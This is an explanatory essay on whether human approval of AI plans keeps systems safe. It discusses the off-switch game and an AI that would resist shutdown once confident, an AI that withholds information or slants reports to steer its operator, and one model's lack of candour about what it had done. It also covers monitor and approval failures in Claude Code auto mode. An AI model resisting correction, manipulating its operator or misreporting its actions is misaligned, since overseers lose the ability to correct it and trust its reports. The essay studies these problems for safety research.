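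Garber and colleagues show that improving the operator's knowledge can make the AI ask her less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the operator at first sees only the first digit of her version number, and the AI's best policy is to ask about every piece of code. Once she can see the whole number, the AI should run one of the two kinds of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. The AI can also ask less often when it has less information, or when it can send more messages but still can't tell her everything it knows. In one construction, adding a single message to the AI's vocabulary changes it from always asking to almost never asking.

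This is partly because asking gives the operator information. In the file example, an operator who knows the AI's policy can infer from the question that the code is the newer kind. But similar results hold for an operator who draws no such inferences. Giving her more information can even lower the payoff, which could give the AI a reason to withhold it.

In all these examples, the AI skips the question because skipping it is better for the operator, so it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoffs in such a model may leave out some of what a person cares about. If the table for the file example omits the operator's fear of losing a particular photograph, the AI will still run the older code without asking, and she won't get the chance to mention it. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such situations arise in practice.

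### When the AI stops being unsure

An AI that keeps learning about its operator won't stay 60% sure. If it defers because it has something to learn from the operator, it will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay that includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, gives the example of an AI with three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer tries to switch it off. The AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong, but it has only an even chance of guessing which of the other two theories is right. People left to themselves will pursue what they really want, so the AI may do better by its own standard if it lets the programmer switch it off. The case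 for allowing the shutdown looks even stronger if the AI has a million theories.

Yudkowsky objects that the AI has a better option, which is to refuse to shut down, find out which theory is correct, and then act on it. In this story people don't want the world filled with office supplies of any colour, so nothing the AI learns will save them.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the operator's decision is the AI's only source of information about U. They warned that an AI with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats the warning and adds that deference also depends on how well calibrated the AI is.

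In the oncologist's case, the veto quickly loses value as the AI becomes more confident. Asking her adds 6 when the AI is 60% confident, 1 at 95%, and 0.02 at 99.9%, where an error rate of 0.2% is enough to make asking pointless. The loss of value does no harm if the AI's confidence is justified, because she would have approved the plan 999 times in 1,000.

But suppose the designers built the AI to explain her decisions only in terms of survival and pain. It can't learn that she cares about the piano, however long it watches her. When she rejects a drug that numbs the fingers, the AI has to attribute the rejection to fatigue or carelessness. If she rejects one in five of the plans it considers good and all of those it considers bad, asking her appears to yield 7.6 and going ahead 8.5. The vetoes that should have corrected the AI therefore lead it to stop asking.

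In Yudkowsky's view, an AI that expects to know enough later to act on its own already has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

Russell's approach is to build AI for assistance games, in which a machine tries to maximise a person's payoff without knowing at the start what that payoff is. The off-switch game is a very small example. He replied that Yudkowsky's example works only because the AI began by giving zero probability to everything people might want other than office supplies. If it started with a sensible range of possible values, it would gradually converge on the true ones, acting cautiously and asking permission along the way. Refusing to shut down in order to keep observing is also an action, and the AI should ask about that too unless it is certain that it's harmless. Russell added that if the AI ended up with values 0.1% different from the true ones, people would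 still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

Yudkowsky answered that the AI can stop asking while it is still uncertain, once it no longer expects the answers to be worth the trouble. He also thinks that any learning rule people currently know how to state would settle on something far from human values. He agreed that looking for a better rule is progress, but argued that if the rule contains a mistake, the AI won't let anyone correct it.

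In the essay, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Russell is right that the paperclip story assumes the failure from the start. But his 99.9% figure assumes that a small error in the values leads to a small loss. The AI that ignores the piano omits one item from a long list, yet this patient could lose most of what she cares about. Whether a broad starting range would prevent such omissions depends on how well designers can specify that range and the link between what people do and what they want. Neither side has shown that specifying them is easy or impossible.

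A designer who agrees with Yudkowsky can still want a veto, but needs an AI that accepts it for some reason other than uncertainty about the operator's values. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes giving an AI several separate values and proves that they guarantee corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown, in a version of the partially observable game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the scheme as lexicographic, meaning that the values are strictly ranked and no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. Elliott Thornley proposes an AI with no preference between running for a longer time and a shorter one. Neither approach requires the AI to be unsure what its operator wants, so neither gives it a reason to resist being switched off once it thinks it knows.

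## Predicting which plans the operator would reject

In the off-switch game, somebody has already chosen the plan, and the AI only decides whether to ask about it. A real system has to find a plan first. If it considers a million ways to treat the cancer patient, it can't show the oncologist all of them. The first half of the objection to plan approval, which concerns the filter, starts from that problem:

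1. An operator can review only a few plans.
2. A capable planner considers a great many plans, and most of them have some side effect that the operator wouldn't accept.
3. So the system has to discard most plans without showing them to her.
4. To discard the right ones, it has to predict what she would object to.
5. Any of her values could be the reason for an objection.
6. So the filter needs all of her values.

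### Where the argument holds and where it fails

Evidence from AI coding tools supports the claim that people can't review very much. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, used to ask permission by default before running commands or changing files on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that people had stopped reading them.

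Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with the automatic check. But real users would probably get tired of approval requests too.

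Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, against 3% of requests for a single permission. Some of those rejections must have been matters of taste, and the figure doesn't measure how many bad plans users approved. Still, it suggests that people read plans when they see only a few, which is encouraging for plan approval as long as something else keeps the number of plans low.

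Whether most of the candidate plans are bad depends on where they come from. Karnofsky's program goes through all possible actions, nearly all of which would be terrible. A good doctor thinks of perhaps four treatments, none of them terrible, and a language model that reasons like a doctor might do the same. But then whatever suggests the plans contains the knowledge that the filter would have needed. The objection is about what the whole system has to contain, so moving that knowledge out of the filter doesn't really answer it.

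In some personal notes, a forum user named Eli sketched a planning system that could use a model of the human in two ways. One part of the system would simulate the world and generate hundreds or even millions of plans for reaching a goal. The model of the human would then rank the plans by how much the human would like them. Eli had nearly written "by how likely the human is to approve them", but realised that this would reward plans for deceiving the human. The model could also prune plans during the search, so that the planner gradually learned to think in ways a person would endorse.

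Even if there are too many plans to review one at a time, the operator can reject them in bulk. The oncologist might say that she won't accept tissue from anyone who hasn't agreed to donate it, which rules out thousands of plans she never has to see. This specifies one of her values, but only because it came up.

A filter can also discard plans without predicting what the operator would object to. It could reject every plan that changes a lot, which is the idea behind low impact, or every plan that affects anything she hasn't said it may affect. It would discard many plans she would have been happy with, possibly all of them.

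Few of the operator's values bear on any one task, though any of them could lead her to object to some plan. An AI that chooses among three licensed drugs can harm the patient's fingers, liver and savings, but it can't destroy the last copy of a Bach fugue. How much the filter needs to encode therefore depends on how many kinds of thing the AI can affect. For a machine as powerful as the Outcome Pump, that might well include everything the operator cares about.

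A filter with gaps can still be useful, because the operator has to approve whatever gets through it. The final step of the argument, from "any value could matter" to "the filter needs them all", depends on such a filter being useless.

### What a filter with gaps is worth

An invented example shows how a filter and an operator might work together. Suppose every plan affects 20 things the operator cares about, and a random plan has an independent 50% chance of leaving each one unharmed. She accepts only plans that leave all 20 unharmed, which is 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. If a filter lets through only plans that leave a given 15 of the 20 unharmed, she would accept 1 in 32 of those plans. If the filter covers 19, she would accept half.

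Now suppose that she approves every good plan and wrongly approves a fraction e of the bad ones. If g is the share of plans that are good, the chance that the first plan she approves is bad is

e(1 − g) / (g + e(1 − g))

The last column of the table uses an e of 1%.

| Situation | Share of plans that are good | Plans a perfect operator would review, on average | Chance that the first approved plan is bad, if e is 1% |
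|---|---|---|---|
| 20 things at stake, no filter | 1 in 1,048,576 | about a million | 99.99% |
| 20 things at stake, filter secures 15 | 1 in 32 | 32 | 24% |
| 20 things at stake, filter secures 19 | 1 in 2 | 2 | 1% |
| 3 things at stake, no filter | 1 in 8 | 8 | 6.5% |

The filter improves safety as well as saving the operator effort, even if she is rather careful. Without it, an operator who errs 1% of the time will approve a plan after about a hundred, long before she has reviewed a million, and that approval is almost certainly a mistake.

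But the filter doesn't have to be complete. One that covers all but one of the 20 things reduces the risk from near certainty to 1%. A narrow task with only three things at stake is fairly safe without a filter.

These results depend heavily on how often the operator misses bad plans. Anthropic's testers missed about 86% of dangerous commands. If the operator missed bad plans at that rate, the first plan she approved would be bad 46% of the time, even with 19 things secured. That comparison is harsh, since the testers were clicking through a stream of small requests, but a 1% miss rate may be too optimistic.

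The calculation also assumes that she spots the flaws the filter misses as reliably as any others. If she never notices problems with the twentieth thing, she approves every plan the filter passes, and half of them are bad, rather than 1%. If the filter secures 15 things and she never notices problems with the other five, 97% of the plans she approves are bad. The filter could easily miss the same flaws she does if the designers train it on her past decisions, because she will never have rejected a plan for a flaw she can't see.

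Anthropic's experiment may show the same problem. The published counts imply, by subtraction, that the automatic check let 116 of the dangerous commands through and that the testers caught 6 of those, or about 5%. They caught 137 of the 937 commands that the check blocked, or about 15%. Six is a small number, but the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. Presumably some commands looked less dangerous to both people and software.

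In Eli's design, the filter and the warnings rely on the same model of the human. If that model lacks an important preference, a plan with an abhorrent element can rank highly, and nothing draws the operator's attention to that element. As a partial remedy, Eli proposes that teams of people spend a very long time exploring the simulated outcome.

Eli also worries that the planner will find high-ranking plans by exploiting the model's blind spots, which would make the coin tosses in the illustration too optimistic. A planner looking for the cheapest plan that passes the filter would sacrifice anything the filter ignores if that lowered the cost. For example, if nearly all the cheapest treatments numb the fingers and the filter doesn't check the fingers, only 1% of the plans that reach the oncologist might spare them, instead of half. If the other 19 things were secure and the oncologist misjudged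 1% of plans, the first plan she approved would be bad about half the time.

A partial model of the operator's values can be enough, but only if the operator can see what the model leaves out and the planner isn't optimizing hard in ways that exploit those omissions. Even if a filter covers 95% of her values, half the plans it passes can be unsafe.

### Degrees of "do what I mean"

Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* describes how much an AI might understand about its user, with curing cancer as its main example. The lowest level is an AI with no understanding of human intentions. Told to cure a cancer, it might propose removing the tumour in a way that kills the patient, because it doesn't start out knowing that anyone would mind. The user has to vet every side effect separately.

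The next level up is "Do What You Don't Know I Dislike". The AI now has a general notion of human health and knows that people usually prefer plans that preserve it, so it will propose sealing any blood vessels it cuts, even if nobody mentioned them. The user still reviews the plan but needs fewer rounds of questions to get a good one.

At the next level, "Do What You Know I Understood", the AI also models the user's beliefs, so it can report where the user's expectations differ from its own.

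"Do What I Know I Mean" requires an explicit psychological model that predicts how users behave, not just a list of what matters to them. Such an AI could read a lot of online writing and guess that someone who asks it to cure a person's cancer wants that person to be healthier. The next level is "Do What I Don't Know I Mean", where the AI notices that the user might change their mind if they knew something more. Unless people have very good reason to trust the model, Arbital recommends that the AI warn the user rather than act on its prediction of what they would have said. The top level is coherent extrapolated volition, where the AI acts on what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, which leaves an operator little to approve.

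The step from the bottom level to "Do What You Don't Know I Dislike" is the important one for the argument about filters. An AI that knows people care about health can rule out a huge number of cancer treatments without knowing how this patient would trade months of life against the use of her fingers, let alone all her values. The higher levels would let it make more of those trades correctly but also bring risks.

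If the AI uses its model of the user to generate plans, some of which nobody fully checks, the model in effect becomes a very complicated goal, which is hard to train and likely to break. Arbital suggests there may be less danger if the model only flags problems in plans that come from a simpler process. That counts against Eli's idea of using the model to guide the search, but only flagging problems saves less work, since the simpler process may rarely produce a good plan.

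An accurate model of human psychology also makes it easier to deceive people if something else goes wrong. If the model is detailed enough, it might be a mind that the AI could harm, a risk Arbital calls "mindcrime". A very advanced AI might also expose its user to dangerous ideas while asking what they want. In Arbital's example, the AI reasons that a much wiser version of the user would want to stare at a glowing spiral for two minutes, and asks whether the user finds this argument valid. Even if everything works, programmers who can immediately get anything they wish for, without effort or danger, may be tempted to misuse that power.

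The most important risk for approval is what Arbital calls the "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", where the AI is almost always right but occasionally very wrong, and the user has stopped looking for mistakes. The user might stop checking altogether when the AI is right 99% of the time rather than 99.999999%. Over 10,000 plans, 99% accuracy means about a hundred bad plans, while 99.999999% means a 1 in 10,000 chance of any.

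Improving the filter can therefore make the whole system less safe. In the illustration, a filter that secures 15 things and an operator who misses 1% of bad plans together lead to a bad plan 24% of the time. If the designers improve the filter until it secures 19, but the operator starts to miss half of the bad plans because they have become rare, the figure rises to 33%. The decline among Anthropic's testers, from 17% to 5%, suggests that such carelessness can set in within a single session.

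### Deciding when to ask

An AI that asks its operator about only some of its plans needs a way to decide which ones. This problem came up in an online argument over *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a 2015 paper by the AI researcher Richard Loosemore. The paper criticizes stories in which someone tells a superintelligent AI to make people happy and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argued that an AI that intelligent would notice that the plan contradicted nearly everything it knew about happiness. It would also know that its own reasoning could go wrong, so if it were sensibly designed, it would stop and switch to a safe mode.

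In the discussion, Loosemore gave the example of a gardening AI that has to pick strawberries and somehow concludes that it must use a flamethrower. The AI knows the strawberries will reach the kitchen as charcoal, and it can hear the people there protesting. Loosemore thought so much evidence against the plan would be more than enough to stop it.

One commenter asked what would make the AI submit a plan for approval. People's objections can't prompt it, because they haven't heard the plan yet. The AI could submit every action, but probably no one wants that. As the commenter understood Loosemore's reply, the rule for when to ask would be very complex and depend heavily on context. The commenter accepted this as a defensible design choice.

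It's defensible, but it concedes much of the objection. A complex, context-dependent rule for recognising plans that people might object to sounds a lot like a model of what they value. Loosemore expected the AI to get this from its general knowledge. He had in mind a system that weighs thousands of weak constraints at once, so that a terrible plan could pass only if most of them failed independently. That would be very reassuring if the failures were independent, but if the constraints all come from the same training data, one omission could affect many of them.

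Another critic pointed out that someone objects to almost everything. Some people think plants matter morally, so the AI might have to ask before it picks a strawberry. If the AI asks whenever anyone might mind, the operator is back to approving every action, but if it asks only about objections it considers serious, somebody has to tell it which ones those are.

Still, an AI needs to know less about human values to know when to ask than to know the answer. The hospital's AI can recognise that a patient might care about numb fingers without knowing whether this patient would accept them for six more months of life. It needs a list of what might matter, but the operator can decide how much each item matters. If something is missing from the list, the AI predicts no objection and carries on without asking in the cases where a question would have helped most.

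### Asking about side effects instead of plans

One way around this is to forbid changes by default. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) studies a robot that follows this rule. The paper describes the world as a list of features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open. The robot knows that it may change some features and must leave others alone, and it treats any feature it isn't sure about as forbidden until the user says otherwise.

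In their example, the robot has to turn off a switch in another part of a building as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. Two slower routes involve opening a door and moving a box, which might contain something fragile. The slowest goes round all the boxes but still needs the door. A third box and another door lie on none of these routes. The robot knows exactly what each action would do but not which of the changes the user would mind.

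The robot doesn't have to ask the user about every feature. It first plans the best route assuming it may change anything, and lists the carpet because this route would dirty it. It then plans again with the carpet off limits, which adds a box and a door to the list. It repeats this with different combinations of the listed features off limits until the list stops growing. Zhang and colleagues prove that this finds every route that could be best under some set of answers. In the example, only the carpet, one door and two boxes matter. The robot never needs to know how the user feels about the third box, because no answer about it would change what the robot does.

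Zhang and colleagues then suppose that the robot already has one safe route and may interrupt the user once, to ask about at most k features. Let C be the set of features that the user really would allow it to change, and let u(Q, C) be the value of the best safe plan the robot can follow after asking about the features in Q. The maximum regret of asking about Q is the most that the robot could lose by not having asked about some other set Q′ of the same size:

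MR(Q) = max over Q′ and C of [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)]

The robot picks the question with the smallest maximum regret. In a variant of the example where the robot could close the door after itself, this rule led it to ask whether it could open the door and whether it could dirty the carpet. Under a simpler rule, which adds features to the question greedily, the robot asked about leaving the door open instead, which was a waste because closing the door takes only one extra step.

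They tested the method in 1,500 trials on a 6-by-6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. It always found a question as good as the one found by checking every possibility, and took much less time than that search as k grew. The greedy rule did nearly as well for small questions but worse for larger ones. When the robot could ask about almost everything, even random choices worked well. The method helped most when all ten carpets mattered and the robot could ask about only four.

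A follow-up paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), considers a robot that starts with no route it knows to be safe. The robot asks about one feature at a time and tries to use as few questions as possible to find a safe plan or prove that none exists. Suppose two routes share one obstacle and each has one more of its own. The probability that the user allows the robot to disturb an obstacle is 0.5 for the shared one and 0.6 for each of the others. If the robot asks first about the feature most likely to get a yes, it needs 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with the shared obstacle, it needs only 1.7, because a no rules out both routes. In simulations, two quick methods for choosing questions needed close to the fewest possible.

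These results weaken the argument at two points. The robot avoids unacceptable side effects without predicting the user's objections, because it makes no change that the user hasn't cleared. It also needs to learn about only the values that could affect its choice of plan. The same approach would help with the 20 things in the illustration, where the operator could answer 20 questions about what the plans touch instead of reviewing a million plans.

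However, somebody has to write the list of features. Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot already has it and that the human understands every item. If a hospital's list left out feeling in the fingers, the robot would numb a patient's fingers without asking. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) addresses this problem with the example of an agent that pushes a box over a rug without knowing that this dirties the rug.

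A longer list causes the opposite problem, because every treatment changes the temperature of the room, the position of the bedsheets and the contents of the bin, and an AI that had to leave all of these alone could do nothing. So someone has to declare in advance that changes to most features are harmless, which takes some knowledge of what people value. It takes less than a full specification of human values, though, because nobody has to say how much each thing matters.

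The yes-or-no answers are also a limitation. The oncologist might accept numb fingers in return for another year of life but not for another week. Zhang and colleagues mention that permission to change one feature could depend on the state of others, but in the worst case there would then be as many combinations to consider as there are possible states of the world.

### Filters that learn from people's decisions

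Another approach is to learn from the permissions people have already given. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the US to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide whether it could share particular data, such as a passport number, with tools such as a travel-booking service. Participants could answer "always" or "never", or they could say yes or no for now and ask to be asked again next time.

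Wu and colleagues then built a model to predict the answers. It combined a language model, which read a description of the person and some of their earlier decisions, with a method that looked for other people who had answered similarly. In a test on 7,563 decisions from 181 participants, it was right 85.1% of the time. It would have allowed 15.2% of the requests that participants refused, and refused 14.8% of those they allowed.

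About 69% of the decisions in the test were grants, so a program that granted every request would have scored about 69%. The model scored slightly worse, 66.9%, when it had only a description of the person. Adding the person's decisions on one to four earlier tasks raised its score to 77.7%. So a few of a person's own decisions helped the model predict what that person would allow much more than general facts about people did.

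The test was also easier than real use would be, because Wu and colleagues counted only "always" and "never" answers. This excluded the cases where participants chose to be asked again, which on average were more than half. The model also did much worse on some people than on others. It was right only 49% of the time for one participant, who shared data freely in some areas of life and refused in others.

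When the model decided only the cases where it was most confident and left the rest to the user, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but the user still had to make about three-quarters of the decisions. The planner would have to decide far more cases itself, because it needs to discard nearly all of its candidate plans before the operator sees them.

The model was also learning to match people's answers, which were sometimes mistaken. Wu and colleagues included some requests for data that the tool didn't need. When participants wrongly believed the tool needed it, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A filter that predicted those answers perfectly would share the data too, and the operator who gave those answers would be unlikely to notice.

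Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate model that reads the user's messages and Claude's proposed action, then decides whether to block the action. It is meant to catch dangerous actions that users didn't intend without constantly asking them for approval. The model doesn't try to learn each user's preferences. It applies more than twenty rules about things like destroying data or sending it to outsiders, and it treats anything Claude chooses to do on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

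In tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The 17% is a rough estimate because there were so few real cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation that used deliberately ambiguous requests, found a considerably higher miss rate.

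Anthropic later compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose the mode themselves, so the difference may partly reflect who chose which mode and for what work. The comparison also relied on a model's grading. Anthropic wrote that the automatic check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes.

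In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user had asked Claude to tidy up some proposed changes to a program, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Adding more human values to the check wouldn't have prevented that error, because the missing information was what this user had meant to allow.

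## Presenting a plan so that approval is informed

Suppose the filter has done its job and three plans for treating the cancer patient reach the oncologist. She knows only what the AI tells her about them. The second half of the objection to plan approval concerns the report, the part of the system that chooses what to tell her and how:

1. A plan has more consequences than anyone can read about.
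2. So the report has to leave most of them out.
3. A fair report includes the ones that matter to the operator.
4. Which ones matter depends on her values.
5. So the report needs her values.

It is hard to dispute that a plan has many effects and that an operator can't review them all. A course of chemotherapy changes the patient's blood count every day, uses up syringes, and keeps her daughter away from work on Thursdays. A complete description would run to thousands of pages, and if the plan also relied on stolen bone marrow, nobody would read far enough to find out.

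The last step is too strong, because choosing what to mention takes less knowledge than choosing what to do. Suppose the oncologist would rate a drug at +10 before counting its side effects. The drug will certainly make the patient's hair fall out, which she would rate at −4. It will also numb the patient's fingers. The AI thinks there is a 90% chance she would rate the numbness at −1 and a 10% chance she would rate it at −30, since she may know something about the patient that the AI doesn't.

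On average, the two side effects do almost equal harm, 4 for the hair and 3.9 for the fingers. If the AI mentions only the hair, the oncologist approves the drug anyway, so mentioning it doesn't improve her decision. If it mentions only the fingers, she rejects the drug in the 10% of cases where approving it would have left the patient worse off by 20. Mentioning the fingers is therefore worth 0.1 × 20 = 2. In general, the value of mentioning something is the chance that it changes the decision times the size of the mistake it prevents.

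As with deciding when to ask, the AI only has to know that the patient's fingers might matter a great deal, but it needs a similarly rough idea of the importance of everything a plan might affect. Several drawbacks can also together be a reason to refuse a plan, even if none would be enough alone.

### Yudkowsky's reply to the tool proposal

Karnofsky's program for a tool AI ends with the line `report($leading_action)`. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky called four parts of the program "magical", meaning that nobody had explained how they would work. These parts are understanding what the user wants, predicting what each action would lead to, finding a good plan without going through every possible action, and explaining the plan to the user.

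Explaining a plan is difficult even if the AI is not deceptive. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends moving a pawn and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. Similarly, an AI might recommend a DNA sequence that produces a cancer-curing protein, and no human could verify that the protein would fold as the AI predicts.

Users who have had to take a dozen answers on faith will want to require that plans be understandable. The program then has to choose its words by their effect on the reader, and Yudkowsky argued that other things start to go wrong at this point. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI answers that the patient will die soon, whatever anyone does, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease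 at no cost and makes the prediction true.

In this example, the designers score reports by how accurate their predictions are. If they instead scored reports by how good the outcome is for the user, the AI might tell the user something false to bring about an outcome it counts as good. If they scored reports by how happy the user is, the AI would have a reason to talk the user into taking drugs. Yudkowsky didn't claim that any particular failure was certain.

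One reader noticed that the AI is inconsistent, since it tells the patient that the disease can't be cured but counts the patient's death as a cure. That is a flaw in the example, but a prediction that comes true because somebody reads it would still score well for accuracy.

Another reader objected that Google Maps, which Karnofsky had used as his example of a tool, does none of this. It finds a route between two points without modelling the driver or trying to influence anyone. The reader thought Yudkowsky had attacked one very powerful kind of tool and ignored all the others. Someone replied that the argument was about AI with general intelligence, which Google Maps doesn't have.

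Google Maps shows that a report can be useful without a model of its reader, but its designers already knew that drivers care about time and distance and built the display around them. A driver who would rather not pass the hospital where her mother died has to notice for herself that the route goes past it. She can do this because she knows the town and can see the whole plan on one screen, whereas the oncologist has neither advantage with a new protein.

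Yudkowsky wrote in the same reply that he had also tried to describe precisely what people gain when a human "approves a suggestion" from an AI, but hadn't made much progress.

### Reports that need fewer values

A report that lists a plan's largest changes could depend less on the operator's values, but it could also leave out effects the operator cares about. By most physical measures, the largest effects of chemotherapy include the litres of fluid that go through the patient's veins, while numb fingers come from damage to very thin nerves. The only visible difference between a willing donor and an unwilling one may be a signature, so the oncologist's list would include a flood in the hospital but not a forged consent form. Designers of low-impact AI face the same difficulty because they also need a measure of change.

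The AI could instead work at the level that Arbital calls "Do What You Know I Understood" and report where its forecast differs from what the operator expects. When the oncologist reads "a transplant from a matched donor", she assumes that the donor agreed. The AI predicts that the donor won't have agreed, so it has to tell her. It can leave out the nausea from chemotherapy, because she already knows about it. Under the same rule, the AI would have reported the explosion in the burning building, since no one who asks for a rescue expects an explosion.

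This seems to be the most promising of the less demanding methods, but it still requires some knowledge of human values. The oncologist may expect the infusion to finish at 3:00 while the AI expects 3:04, and there will be thousands of differences like that. Something has to select which ones to report. Arbital seems to assume that the AI can do this, since it places the level above the one where an AI has a general notion of what people consider significant. Yudkowsky's 2012 reply has a similar gap. He suggested that a formal version of "describe the consequences" would tell the AI to bring the user's beliefs about relevant consequences closer to reality, but deciding what is relevant takes some knowledge of the user's values.

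Comparing forecasts also fails where the operator has no forecast. The oncologist knows that the drug can numb the fingers, so the AI has no difference to report. But if she has never considered what the patient does with her hands, she can have accurate beliefs about the drug's side effects and still approve it when she would later regret doing so.

Another method is for the AI to answer the operator's questions, so that she supplies the values by choosing what to ask. She might ask where the marrow comes from, or what the patient won't be able to do in a year's time. But she won't learn about problems she doesn't think to ask about. The user of the Outcome Pump would never have asked whether it was going to blow up the building. The answers can also be true but useless, as when the AI says that the marrow comes from "a donor with a compatible tissue type". A hospital could improve the questions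 by having a lawyer, a nurse and the patient's daughter contribute to a standing list, which would bring more people's values into the decision with fairly little effort.

Designers could also keep the choice of plan separate from the choice of wording. One commenter on Karnofsky's proposal expected tools to work like this by default. One part of the system would pick a treatment for its medical effects, and another would describe it under fixed headings, without being rewarded for winning approval. That deals with the easiest cure, where the AI used the report itself to get rid of the disease. But the description would still leave out anything that doesn't fit under a heading.

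The operator's rejections make this worse. She turns down plans whose flaws appear in the report until she reaches one whose flaws it omits. In the earlier illustration, if the headings covered only 15 of the 20 things at stake, she wouldn't see what a plan did to the other five, so nearly every plan she approved would harm at least one of them, even if nobody intended it.

It would be quite hard to get a stolen transplant past a system that used all of these methods together, but a small harm of a kind that nobody had listed, expected or asked about would still get through. Another reader of the 2012 debate pointed out that the part that writes the summaries would have to be very intelligent, and that nobody would receive a summary of how it had chosen what to include.

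### Informing and manipulating

Someone can report accurately and still make the decision for the reader. Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) describes a valet to an ageing billionaire. The billionaire wants to look through the family photographs before dividing his money among his grandnephews, but doesn't have time to see them all. By putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top, the valet can change the will without lying. It would be fairer to bring a representative selection, and better still to ask how the billionaire wants to judge his grandnephews and choose photographs relevant to that.

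This advice doesn't cover every case. The billionaire may claim to care only about kindness when the valet knows he also values flattery. If he is going senile, he may want to decide as he would have in his prime but be wrong about what he was like then. Or he may want to leave the money to charity and ask the valet to teach him what makes a charity good, which lets the valet shape his values as well as his choice.

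Armstrong was responding to Christiano, who uses "corrigibility" to mean more than accepting correction and shutdown. In his essay *Corrigibility*, Christiano wants AI systems to help him stay informed about their behaviour, avoid unpleasant surprises and clarify his preferences, so corrigibility in his sense includes fair reporting.

Armstrong thought it very plausible that an AI could learn to avoid threats, tricks and slanted information. But if it can convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour's conversation, no list of forbidden methods will be complete. The AI would have to compare the human's resulting beliefs and values with some ideal of what they should be. Armstrong concluded that this means doing "almost all the work of establishing human values", even if the AI only needs a range of acceptable results. He therefore saw little reason not to have the AI pursue those values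 directly.

His argument is much more convincing for the charity than for the transplant. If the oncologist finishes the report expecting a willing donor and the donor is unwilling, the report has misled her, whatever she values. Detecting this requires comparing her expectations with the AI's, and Armstrong suspected that the problem of accurate answers could be solved. The AI needs a theory of what she ought to conclude only when her decision depends on which of several accurate reports she reads. For example, she might approve an operation if told that 90% of patients survive it, but refuse it if told that 10% die. It's hard to say how many approvals depend on the choice of report, but she is less likely to have settled views about a more unusual plan.

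In the comments below the essay, Christiano agreed that nobody had defined the concept precisely. As a test, he proposed asking the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it says it wants him to believe X, he can tell it it has misunderstood its job, and it will change its behaviour. It could lie, but follow-up questions would probably expose inconsistencies. Hiding those would take an elaborate set of lies, which is a far more blatant failure than a biased choice of photographs.

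Armstrong answered that the AI could say, without lying, that it was helping the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities. The test also relies on the AI being candid, and while o3 was candid about its cheating, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes wasn't candid about what it had done.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised a different problem in the same comments. Suppose the AI honestly tells Christiano that he should probably value X and offers to go through the arguments for and against. If it unknowingly gives some kinds of argument too much weight, and its efforts to be clear also make it persuasive, Christiano could ask any number of questions, get honest answers, and still end up convinced of something false. Christiano replied that he wasn't hoping for an AI that rules out moral error, only for one that changes his values in the way he wants them changed.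 Dai pointed out that people may have only a very vague idea of how they want their values to change, in which case the AI's habits will largely determine how they do.

Wei Dai had already argued that even ordinary helpfulness draws on a great deal of knowledge about the user. Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) responds to Christiano's plan to train AI by splitting difficult tasks into pieces small enough for a person to handle safely. Dai compared this to having a translator work on fragments of a sentence. Translators can recall much of what they know only when they see the whole sentence, and they couldn't write that knowledge down as rules.

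Dai thought the same was true of being helpful while keeping the user in control. To do this, Dai builds a model of the user, uses it to interpret the request, and then balances the request against the user's values and their control over what happens. Much of this process is hidden from introspection. An AI that learns it from people in large pieces may corrupt them, but most of the knowledge is lost if the AI learns it in small pieces. Dai concluded that corrigibility couldn't be learned safely, or at least that it wasn't clear how.

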